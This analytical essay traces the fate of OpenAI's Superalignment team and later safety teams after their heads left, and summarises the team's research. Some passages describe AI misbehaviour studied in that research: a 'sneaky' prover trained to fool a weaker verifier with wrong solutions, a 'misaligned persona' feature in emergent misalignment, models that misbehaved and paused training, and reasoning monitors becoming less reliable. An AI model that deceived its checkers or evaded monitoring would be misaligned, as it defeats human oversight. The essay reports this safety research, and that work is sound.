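But OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting the closure as planned rather than as a scramble after two embarrassing resignations. Its actions that week don't look much like the end of a well-prepared handover. The day after the resignations, VentureBeat asked the company what would happen to the team and had received no answer when it published. The remaining staff learned that the team was closing only after Leike had left. Both leads may also have privately warned the company that they would leave, in which case the integration could have begun weeks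 earlier and still have happened because they were leaving. A dated internal message about the merger would help decide between these possibilities.

Only two days passed between Leike's first post and the news that the team was gone. That was too short for a serious search for new heads, so OpenAI made little effort to keep the team together under someone else. The speed of the closure is the best-known argument that the team depended on its leads, but a company that had already lost interest in the team would have acted just as quickly, because a resignation is a convenient time to close it. The speed therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would have kept the team if Leike had stayed.

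Sutskever's disappearance in November is more informative than Leike's resignation because its cause had less to do with the team. Sutskever lost his influence through a dispute about Altman's conduct. Leike still ran the team, and its research plan didn't change. If the team's compute then fell, as five of Kahn's sources said, the loss of Sutskever is a plausible cause.

In the same week, Altman returned in a stronger position, and directors who had been especially concerned about safety left the board. Campbell testified that she had worried at the time that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". A board with different members might have insisted that OpenAI keep its promise even if Sutskever had never come back to the office. Sutskever was himself one of the departing directors, so his value as a team lead is hard to separate from his value as a board member. Few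 heads of safety teams have a vote on whether to fire the chief executive, so the effect of losing Sutskever is weak evidence about the effect of losing other team leads.

About 25 people were still on the team after both leads had left, compared with about 20 at its launch. OpenAI had therefore let the team grow while, according to Kahn's sources, refusing it the compute, which makes it harder to argue that the company had simply abandoned the team. Perhaps executives were willing to pay for salaries but not for large experiments, or they may have approved the new posts before November. In either case, the team did not lose all its support at once. It lasted almost six months under Leike alone, with enough people to do research but too little compute for the plan that he and Sutskever had announced.

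### Kokotajlo's count

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, gave the best-known estimate of how many people left. He said that about 30 staff had been working on issues related to AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by late August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

Kokotajlo's count was a former insider's estimate, and Goldman does not print the list behind it. He counted people anywhere in the company who were concerned with the long-term risks of very powerful AI, and left out the larger number who worked on making current products safe. Goldman identifies eight people who left after the two leads. With Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo himself, that makes eleven of the 14 departures. But people could reasonably disagree about who belonged in the original 30. Superalignment alone still had about 25 members after its leads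 resigned, which leaves little room in his total for researchers from other teams.

The figure of 16 also does not show how many people were still doing the work. Kokotajlo said that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could continue with similar projects. Others may have stayed at OpenAI but changed subject, and a count of people who left the company would miss them. Goldman doesn't mention new recruits, or what share of OpenAI's other researchers left in the same months. Without that share, it isn't possible to say how far the losses exceeded normal turnover at a company whose staff had many other offers.

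OpenAI had lost the people who set the direction of its alignment research, as well as a large part of the staff who carried it out. John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who were both on the list, had written the company's August 2022 alignment plan with Leike. Two years later, all three had left. So had Collin Burns, who had led the research on how models behave on tasks that nobody has checked.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures were not coordinated. He described people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, rather than following their leads. He also spoke of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what they could publish. He had considered leaving before the board crisis, but thought the removal of safety-minded directors had "sealed the deal".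 He admitted that he hadn't known what was going on behind the scenes and could not speak for everyone who had resigned.

His own case fits his explanation, since he left a month before Sutskever and Leike did. Others also left early, and by 21 May Kahn had counted at least six safety researchers, besides the two leads, who had left various OpenAI teams in recent months. Anyone who resigned before their lead can't have been following him, so some broader loss of confidence was already under way. The eight later departures on Goldman's list are harder to interpret, because those researchers had lost their leads and, in some cases, their team, but had also spent longer at a company whose priorities they may have disliked.

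OpenAI did not comment when Goldman first published the article. A day later, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems," believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial. In the statement as Goldman reports it, the company did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or offer its own.

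### What the case can show about cause

Superalignment was short of compute well before May 2024, and Leike named the shortage among his complaints when he explained his resignation. According to OpenAI, the reorganisation also began before the team's leads left. Training a deputy to replace Leike would not have fixed the shortage or prevented the reorganisation. The evidence is therefore strongest against the simplest version of key-person dependence, in which a well-supported team falls apart because its leads leave.

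The leads may still have made a difference. Sutskever probably helped the team get compute while he had influence, though the board changes make the size of that effect impossible to estimate. Leike may have kept the team going in the following months by recruiting, arguing for resources and giving the company a reason to avoid a public break. The closure is consistent with this, but it would also have happened if executives had already decided to merge the team and were waiting for a suitable time. Leike resigned over the conditions he was working under, so his exit isn't a clean test of what happens when a team loses its lead.

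Similar reorganisations elsewhere suggest that a company can break up a safety team without a dramatic resignation. Axios noted in the same week that Google and Meta had also dispersed the members and work of their safety and responsibility teams. Like OpenAI, both companies argued that such work belongs throughout the organisation. Critics replied that a separate team can more easily get resources and a say in decisions.

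OpenAI's budget records could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. Superalignment existed during parts of four quarters, from the third quarter of 2023 to the second of 2024. If its share of compute was low in all four, the company had not yet come close to providing what it announced, even while Sutskever was there to ask for it. If the share fell sharply in early 2024 while other research teams kept theirs, that would be much stronger evidence that his standing had protected the team.

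## What became of the Superalignment research at OpenAI

The Superalignment team produced substantial results in four lines of work: weak-to-strong generalization, sparse autoencoders, AI critics that find bugs in code, and prover-verifier games, in which a model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Three of the four main papers came out in June and July 2024, after OpenAI had closed the team.

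Papers published so soon after a lead leaves are weak evidence that the research survived, because the experiments are usually finished by then and the authors want credit whoever is in charge. Projects started after the departure are better evidence, because researchers had to choose the subject and the company had to agree to fund it.

### John Schulman's three months

Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the alignment work when Sutskever and Leike left, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a forum post from that week. He had helped write the company's 2022 alignment plan and played a key role in launching ChatGPT, so unlike most deputies, he both knew the research and had standing with executives. But OpenAI dissolved the team within days, so Schulman took over projects whose researchers the company was moving elsewhere.

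Schulman left for Anthropic in early August, after about three months in the role. He said he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*). He added that he was confident his old teams would thrive without him.

These reasons fit more than one account of what was happening at OpenAI. A head of alignment who joins a competitor to concentrate on alignment presumably expects to do it better there. But Schulman may have been tired of managing people, which would explain the wish for technical work. Either way, three months was too short to start a major project and publish it, so the papers that came out while he was in charge don't show how he would have led the research.

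### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the main paper on that topic, in December 2023, five months before the leads left. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could do when the labels had no mistakes.

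They used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to a factor of ten million. The tasks were 22 sets of language questions, chess puzzles, and predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling score − weak score)

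If the small model gets 60 percent of answers right and the large one gets 90 percent after training on correct answers, the gap between them is 30 points. A large model that gets 75 percent after learning from the small one has recovered 15 of those points, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR would be 0.8 at 84 percent, and 0 if the large model did no better than the small one.

When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by rewarding the student for confident predictions during training. However, no method worked on every task, and results were especially poor on predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how labs align their models. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback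 would probably scale badly to superhuman models without further work.

The experiment may also have been easier than the real problem. GPT-4 had already learned from a great deal of human writing, including good answers to similar tasks, before it was trained on the small model's answers. A superhuman system would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. It would also be very good at predicting what people think, so it might learn to copy its human supervisors' mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied the small model's.

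Half of the twelve authors had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024. Leike went to Anthropic, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, and Izmailov joined Elon Musk's xAI. Burns and Jeffrey Wu had also left, and OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner before Leike and Sutskever, the two leads, resigned, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI does not appear to have published a direct successor to the paper, although Leike's new team at Anthropic took up the subject.

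The work could also continue outside the large labs. OpenAI released the code and offered $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI, with a particular interest in this subject. Outside researchers can use the method with any pair of models, including small ones. A shortage of compute is therefore less likely to explain why OpenAI published no follow-up, at least for modest experiments.

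### Sparse autoencoders

Two of the researchers who worked on sparse autoencoders stayed at OpenAI and later published new interpretability projects there. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., June 2024) dealt with two obstacles to using the technique on a model as large as GPT-4.

Earlier autoencoders limited the number of active latents with a penalty that also shrank all the values towards zero. Gao and colleagues instead kept a fixed number of the largest latents and set the rest to zero. Another problem was that many latents stop responding to anything during training. Without countermeasures, this could happen to up to 90 percent of them, but it happened to only 7 percent in the team's largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents.

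The result was still far from a full account of GPT-4. When Gao and colleagues replaced the model's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 percent on a measure from earlier research, because that measure compared the damage to GPT-4's predictions with the much greater damage from deleting the activity altogether.

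Tom Dupré la Tour continued to work on autoencoders. In 2025 he and other OpenAI researchers were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow thing badly, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. OpenAI reported that an autoencoder had revealed a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o. The researchers found such features by looking for those whose activity had changed most after the harmful training, although a feature's activity can change without causing the bad behaviour.

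In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) proposed a method that needs only one model. They collected good and bad responses to the same prompt and estimated how much each latent had made the bad response more likely than the good one. Then they turned the latents with the largest estimated effect up or down to see whether the behaviour changed.

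They tried this on a model trained to give false health information and on another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The same latent ranked first in both cases. It was associated with outrage and extreme language, and turning it up increased misaligned behaviour by 53 percent and undesirable endorsement by 40 percent. A related OpenAI paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, identified latents that the harmful training had suppressed and showed that turning them back up could make the models behave better.

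OpenAI was therefore still building on autoencoders nine months after Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given them lower priority. Meanwhile, Leo Gao and his colleagues trained new models instead of taking apart finished ones. Most of the weights in these models were zero, so each component was connected to only a few others. They then looked for circuits, the smallest sets of components that a model needs for a particular task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reported circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Bowen Baker, who had worked on the weak-to-strong paper, was another of the six authors, according to the reference list of *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026).

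This paper appeared 18 months after Superalignment closed, too late to be work left over from that team. Gao was pursuing the same aim with a different method, and he was well placed to know the limits of his earlier one.

### Critics that find bugs

The work on AI critics led to a tool that OpenAI's engineers now use every day. That work began with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out errors in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

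Training a critic requires knowing which criticisms are right, so McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then ranked several criticisms of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT through reward modelling, much as ChatGPT had been trained.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those of human reviewers 63 percent of the time. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each example. Its main weakness was that it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it made fewer false reports than CriticGPT alone and caught about as many real bugs.

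SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the results on 27 June, six weeks after Leike resigned. Collecting the data had taken several months, so the project must have started while he was still in charge.

Maja Trębacz, who co-wrote the CriticGPT paper, was first author of *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025). The paper describes CriticGPT's successor, a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding system. According to the paper, CriticGPT shaped the methods but was made for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical deployment. Tom's Guide, in *AI is better at fixing itself than with human help*, reported that OpenAI had said in 2024 it was starting to use such critics when training its models. The two statements are compatible, since a critic can be good enough to help paid raters and still annoy engineers at work.

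The new reviewer can read all the code in a project and run it, whereas CriticGPT saw only a question and an answer. Trębacz and colleagues also accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. By October 2025 it was checking every proposed code change inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside. When it left a comment, the engineer changed the code 52.7 percent of the time.

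The project also tested an assumption that Leike had relied on since 2018, that judging work is easier than producing it. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. But when the researchers reduced its computation, its performance fell faster on code written by AI than on code written by people. This matters because the old agenda depended on checking work that people had not done themselves. The test could not count bugs that nobody had noticed, so it may have made checking look easier than it is.

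In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz presented the reviewer as "scalable oversight in practice", a term Superalignment would have used too. But she and her colleagues also wrote that the work "is not about preparing for a distant future", whereas Superalignment existed to prepare for future systems.

### Prover-verifier games

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that as a model rewarded only for correct answers got better at school mathematics, people with limited time found its solutions harder to check.

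The remedy used two models, a large prover that wrote solutions and a small verifier that judged them. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct from incorrect solutions written by earlier provers. The prover then trained in two roles. It earned a reward in both for convincing the verifier, but its solution had to be correct in the "helpful" role and wrong in the "sneaky" role.

In an ideal version of the game, the helpful prover would always write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier would reject every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, if provers could be any function, these properties would hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds. Real neural networks can't represent every function, so the proof doesn't guarantee these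 properties for them.

In the experiment, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model rewarded only for correctness, a shortfall the researchers called a "legibility tax". The method also needed problems with known answers, which future alignment research would often lack.

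SiliconANGLE (2024) covered the paper on 17 July, two months after the team closed. Three of the six authors, Leike, Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda, are listed with a note that they did the work while at OpenAI. As with weak-to-strong generalization, OpenAI does not seem to have published a direct successor. There is no public sign that the research continued, though OpenAI may have used the idea in its models without publishing anything.

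### Why some lines continued

Two of the four lines of research led to new published work at OpenAI, and in both cases researchers from the original project were still there to do it.

| Research line | Main paper | Known to have stayed and continued it | New OpenAI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | December 2023 | Nobody | No direct successor found |
| Sparse autoencoders | June 2024 | Gao, Dupré la Tour | Studies of misaligned behaviour; weight-sparse models |
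| AI critics | June 2024 | Trębacz | Codex code reviewer |
| Prover-verifier games | July 2024 | Nobody | No direct successor found |

This suggests that the research depended more on the people doing it than on the leads. Leike co-wrote all four papers and Sutskever two, so their departures affected lines of research that survived as well as lines that didn't. But there are only four cases, and the surviving lines may have continued because they were more obviously useful to OpenAI. A code reviewer is useful to a company that sells a coding product, and finding the cause of a model's bad behaviour helps the people who have to fix it. Neither weak-to-strong generalization nor prover-verifier games had such an obvious use in 2024.

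The staffing explanation is also incomplete, because Gao and Baker had both worked on weak-to-strong generalization and could presumably have continued it. They moved to other subjects, either by choice or because OpenAI assigned them. Burns may have cared most about the question, or the remaining researchers may have thought the first paper had already produced the easy results.

### Alignment research since 2025

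The Superalignment team's technical research continued in several other OpenAI teams rather than in a single successor. The Next Web called Mission Alignment the successor, but that seven-person team promoted the company's stated mission, according to Platformer. Summify's *Mia Glaese* describes Glaese as the vice-president of research leading the teams for alignment, Codex and human data. Having one person lead these teams may have made it easier to build research on critic models into Codex. In July 2026 her role expanded to include safety.

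One of these teams, Alignment Oversight, works on how people can supervise and correct increasingly intelligent systems. That is close to Superalignment's original problem, but Superalignment had given itself four years, while OpenAI's 2026 job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes projects that last three to six months and aim to improve future models directly. Another team, Alignment Science, trains models to do what users mean and to be honest about their failures. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes the team's work on "confessions", which teaches a model to report afterwards where its answer fell short.

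OpenAI started a blog for alignment research in December 2025. Its opening post, *Hello World*, described alignment and safety research as the shared work of many teams. A researcher who had joined the alignment team that January wrote in *Announcing*, a forum post about the launch, that the company had been doing more safety research than expected but had nowhere suitable to publish much of it. If so, the gap in publications after the summer of 2024 makes the decline in research look worse than it was. However, this is an employee's impression, and the post contains no figures.

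Readers of that post disagreed about the researchers' role. OpenAI had described its aim as developing AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own successors. One reader had hoped that a safety team would first ask whether this could be done safely, and oppose it if not. An OpenAI safety researcher replied that the best way to find out was to study a particular approach as the company pursued it, try to fix the problems, and present the evidence if the fixes failed. The researcher admitted that this was riskier than settling the question in advance.

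The most ambitious part of Leike's plan, building an automated AI researcher, has survived as company policy. Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, made it one of OpenAI's main goals. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company would work with the automated researcher on alignment and look for ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself. But the project is now part of OpenAI's general research, and Pachocki also says OpenAI needs it to stay at the frontier.

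Pachocki also called generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment, because models keep encountering situations unlike those in their training. Burns and Sutskever had started from much the same concern. OpenAI now approaches it in other ways, such as choosing training texts that encourage good behaviour and rewarding models for following written principles. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a 2026 OpenAI post, considered the possibility that models learn to misbehave partly by reading about AI systems that do. OpenAI checks whether such training has worked mainly by monitoring models' written reasoning, although Pachocki wrote that this was becoming less reliable.

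OpenAI's research since 2025 keeps several of Superalignment's questions but replaces much of its programme. Work on oversight and interpretability continues, with new methods and more attention to current models, and work on the automated researcher continues on a larger scale. OpenAI no longer has a single team for this research with its own deadline and a public promise of compute. In his September 2026 essay, ten months before Superalignment's deadline, Pachocki judged that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

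In August 2026 Altman said OpenAI had shifted a lot of compute to alignment research and new monitoring systems, according to the newsletter thezvi. He didn't say how much went to alignment research, so the amount can't be compared with the 2023 pledge. The shift came after OpenAI's own models had misbehaved, which had led the company to pause some of its training. Leike had needed to persuade executives to devote compute to a danger they expected later, whereas by 2026 misalignment was already delaying their models.

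## Which teams closed when their heads left and which continued

Between October 2024 and February 2026, the heads of four more safety teams left, three at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The Superalignment research that survived at OpenAI tended to be useful for its products, and something similar might be true of whole teams. A company that needs a team's work for every product launch has to replace a departing head, but it can manage without a team that only gives advice. If so, who uses a team's work should predict its survival better than its head's reputation does.

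### AGI Readiness at OpenAI

Miles Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years. He had been head of policy research and then senior adviser for AGI readiness, and he said his advice was meant for the executives and the board. He thought neither OpenAI nor the rest of the world was ready to develop and manage increasingly powerful AI, and he doubted OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

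Brundage, in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, gave several reasons for leaving and did not rank them. He had no time for some research he considered important. OpenAI's prominence, and the scrutiny its publications drew from many angles, made it hard for him to publish on everything he cared about. He wanted to be less biased about the industry, and for others to see him that way. He had also already told the executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do.

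Meyer reported that Brundage complained of increasingly restrictive limits on publishing, but Brundage's own wording was milder. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policies and thought some constraints were reasonable in industry, but they had become too much for him. Altman commented on a draft of the post, and OpenAI offered to support Brundage's later work with funding, compute credits and early access to models. He therefore had reasons to be tactful, though the offers also suggest that he and the company parted on fairly good terms. His remark about having given his advice could mean that the job was done or that nobody was acting on the advice.

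Brundage's job had been shrinking for some time. His teams had started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders look for ways to make a model misbehave, and led the work on its first system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Both are part of preparing a launch. According to Meyer, his job once covered safety testing methods and current governance questions, but narrowed to a potential superhuman AGI alone. Meanwhile, OpenAI hired senior people with political experience to run other parts of its policy work.

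Brundage then lost the Economic Research team, led by Pamela Mishkin. He wrote that it had been part of AGI Readiness "until recently" and was moving to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Meyer speculated that this may have finally prompted Brundage to leave, but Brundage did not immediately respond to his questions. OpenAI appears to have begun breaking up AGI Readiness while Brundage was still running it.

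Brundage announced his departure and the end of the team in the same post, two days before he left, so OpenAI never tried to run the team under someone else. The remaining staff would go to other teams. Brundage was arranging for some projects to pass to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam was building.

Rosie Campbell was among those who stayed on, but she resigned before the end of the year. She had led a team called Policy Frontiers, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, and had worked closely with Brundage on tests for dangerous capabilities, rules for AI agents and whether AI systems might be sentient. In a farewell message to colleagues, she wrote that with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she could not see a place for herself to continue this kind of work at OpenAI. She was grateful that the company had supported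 such unusual research, but she was unsettled by some of the changes over the past year and the loss of so many people who had shaped its culture.

Campbell's account shows why finding new jobs for a team's staff does not necessarily preserve their work. Kolter testified in 2026 that other OpenAI teams now did some of what AGI Readiness used to do, which is consistent with her experience. The Preparedness team was an obvious fit for tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, but no team was an obvious fit for research on AI sentience.

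Economic research did better because it had a new head with a senior title before Brundage left, but it still lost staff later. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* lists the economist Tom Cunningham among those who had left by early 2026. The article links several departures to disagreements over resources but doesn't specify whether his was one of them.

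### Mission Alignment at OpenAI

Altman announced Mission Alignment, with Achiam as its head, a month before Brundage left. It had six or seven members, and accounts of their task differ. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* describes a team that explained OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and checked that the company's internal operations were consistent with that mission. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, wrote that its purpose was to keep the company's models safe and aligned with human values, which sounds much more technical. Platformer, which broke the news of the closure, gave a description closer to Data Phoenix's. If that description is right, OpenAI could release a model without waiting for anything from the team.

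By February 2026 OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its staff elsewhere. According to Panda, the company called this a "routine reorganisation". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reported that Achiam had told Platformer the team's research was "wrapping up". Explaining a company's mission and checking whether the company keeps to it are ongoing tasks, though individual projects may well have been finished. Panda noted that OpenAI had not revealed where the staff went, so it is hard to tell whether they continued any of the work.

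Achiam stayed at the company as chief futurist, a new post studying how AI might change the world. He planned to work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at OpenAI, and it was unclear whether he would have a team. He left on 24 July 2026, less than six months into the job. *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦, 2026) relays his farewell post, in which he said that he had no special reason for leaving and had long been thinking about it. He also said he thought people could now serve the mission outside a frontier lab too.

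Many other senior people left OpenAI that summer, including its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites an anonymous source who called the departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. The source may have meant only the commercial executives, and the remark is poor evidence about Achiam.

OpenAI had already recruited someone for similar work. In June 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said he would lead a new team called Strategic Futures and help shape OpenAI's policy on frontier AI and its internal governance (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Ball and Achiam were to have a short handover, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (凤凰网, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, welcomed Ball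 as someone who had thought seriously about risk, governance and "what comes next".

Those subjects overlap with Brundage's. OpenAI closed AGI Readiness in October 2024, and about 20 months later it was setting up another team to advise it on governing very powerful AI. It apparently still wanted such advice, though from a different person and perhaps with a different emphasis. The new team might not do Campbell's kind of research.

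### Model policy at OpenAI

Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's model policy team, which decides how models should respond to sensitive requests. She worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year she led research on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or a mental health crisis. She left at the end of 2025 and then joined Anthropic.

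Vallone's reasons for leaving are less clear than Brundage's. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East includes her in the same list of departures as Cunningham. Staff had told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was moving resources from exploratory research to the models behind ChatGPT. That would have been a stronger reason to leave for someone doing long-term research than for Vallone, whose team worked on those models. She may still have disagreed with the company about resources, but the article does not establish that she did.

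OpenAI's model policy team continued after Vallone left. Kolter listed it among the company's current safety teams when he testified in 2026. OpenAI has also advertised for a senior specialist in biological and chemical risks to join the team (*Model Policy Manager*), but the advertisement is undated, so Kolter's testimony is the better evidence.

The advertisement does show how closely the work is tied to OpenAI's products. A question about a pathogen, for example, may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to make a weapon. The new specialist would sort such requests into categories and write rules for answering them. Other staff would use the categories to choose training data, build tests and monitor the model after release. Without this work, the engineers would have no agreed standard for training or testing the next model.

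OpenAI also continued to work on mental health, Vallone's own subject, after she left. The team's areas of focus include mental health and the safety of teenagers. In February 2026, about two months after her departure, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and a plan to let adult users name a trusted contact who would be notified if the user might need support. Vallone may have started some of this work before she left.

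The model policy team belongs to Safety Systems, which Jain took over from Heidecke in July 2026. OpenAI does not name Vallone's direct successor in the advertisement or the February update, but the team was part of a larger department whose head could assign her duties to someone else.

Outside pressure would also have given OpenAI good reason to continue its mental health research even if no product launch depended on it. Several families had sued the company after relatives took their own lives following conversations with its chatbot, and the US Senate had held hearings on the subject. In its February update, OpenAI reported that a court had combined a number of such cases in California and that lawyers planned to file more.

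### Safeguards research at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 and led its safeguards research team from its formation in early 2025. The team looked for ways to reduce the risks from AI. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Sharma's work at the company included studying why models flatter users and agree with them too readily, developing defences against the use of AI for bioterrorism, and writing one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

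Sharma left on 9 February 2026, the day he published a two-page letter to his colleagues. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* quotes his warning that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, not only from AI or biological weapons. According to VKTR's *A World in Peril*, he said he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and at Anthropic. Tech Brew reported that he felt constant pressure to set aside what mattered most and that he planned to study poetry.

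When Leike left OpenAI, he complained of specific problems, such as a lack of compute. The published passages of Sharma's letter include no such complaint about his team's staff or resources. He was unhappy with some of the pressures at Anthropic, but he also seems to have wanted a different life. If his team was well supported until he left, its later history would be a better test than Superalignment's of how much a team depends on its leader.

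The reporters who covered his resignation named no successor and did not establish whether the team stayed together. Anthropic clearly still needed research on misuse. In the same week, according to Tech Brew, it published a safety report on its latest model that found an "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse", including some help with chemical weapons. But the company could have met that need either by keeping the team under a new head or by dividing its work among others.

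### Does work on launches protect a team?

| Team | Size | Who used its work | Why the head left or moved | What happened within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Not stated | Executives and the board | Limits on publishing, a wish for independence, much of the job done | Closed at once; economists went to Chatterji, others to various teams |
| Mission Alignment | Six or seven | Employees and the public | Given a new post when the team closed; resigned five months later | Staff moved to undisclosed teams; Ball began a new advisory team |
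| Model policy | Not stated | Staff who train, test and monitor models | No clear public reason | Continued within Safety Systems |
| Safeguards research | Not stated | Probably staff who protect Anthropic's models from misuse | Personal values and concern about several global crises | Unknown |

AGI Readiness and model policy fit the proposed explanation. OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, which advised its leaders, and kept the model policy team, which wrote rules for its models. Mission Alignment fits only in part. It was an advisory team and it closed, but not because its head had left. Either OpenAI no longer wanted the team or, as Achiam maintained, its research was ending. Sharma's team can't count for or against the explanation until it is known whether the team continued.

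That leaves one closure and one survival, both at the same company, and other differences between the two teams could explain them equally well. Lawsuits made the model policy team's work urgent, and its larger department could absorb the loss of its head. AGI Readiness had neither advantage and was already losing responsibilities before Brundage resigned. The Preparedness team is a possible counterexample, since OpenAI needs its tests before releasing a model yet reportedly broke it up, which the company denies.

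Product ties also don't easily explain why economic research survived the closure of AGI Readiness, since no model launch obviously depends on it. Chatterji's appointment probably mattered more, because it gave the economists a senior head of their own.

The explanation may work better for tasks than for teams. Red teaming and system cards began under Brundage, but by 2024 his job no longer included safety testing. A company is unlikely to abandon work it needs for every launch, but it may give that work to the people who build and release its models. The original team then keeps only the subjects that have no deadline, so it is easier to close. In that case, a lead who makes a task indispensable may lose control of it as a result. This version fits AGI Readiness better than the simpler one, but it is partly based on Brundage's career, so it needs testing on other teams.

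Advisory teams may also depend on their heads in a way that model policy does not. Altman announced Mission Alignment and its head together, and Strategic Futures began with Ball's hiring. An adviser is useful only while executives want to hear from that person, so the team also depends on the executives. If the executives lose interest, the team may close even though the adviser is willing to stay.

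## Safety posts that changed hands: Preparedness and safety systems at OpenAI

OpenAI has promised in writing to test its models for catastrophic risks before releasing them, whoever is in charge of the tests, so this work has deadlines that an advisory team's does not. The head of Preparedness, who must make sure the tests happen, has changed repeatedly since 2023, and the post was empty for about ten months. Safety Systems, the larger department that deals with models in use, has had three heads since 2024. These changes make the two posts a good test of whether a written duty is still carried out after the person responsible for it leaves.

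### The duty as OpenAI first wrote it

OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy (a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without people). Staff rated each risk low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

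The Preparedness team ran the tests, forecast future risks and sent a monthly report to leadership and the board. A Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company assessed the evidence and recommended what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Leadership could also act without the advisory group. The head of Preparedness could therefore only give evidence, and never had the power to stop a model.

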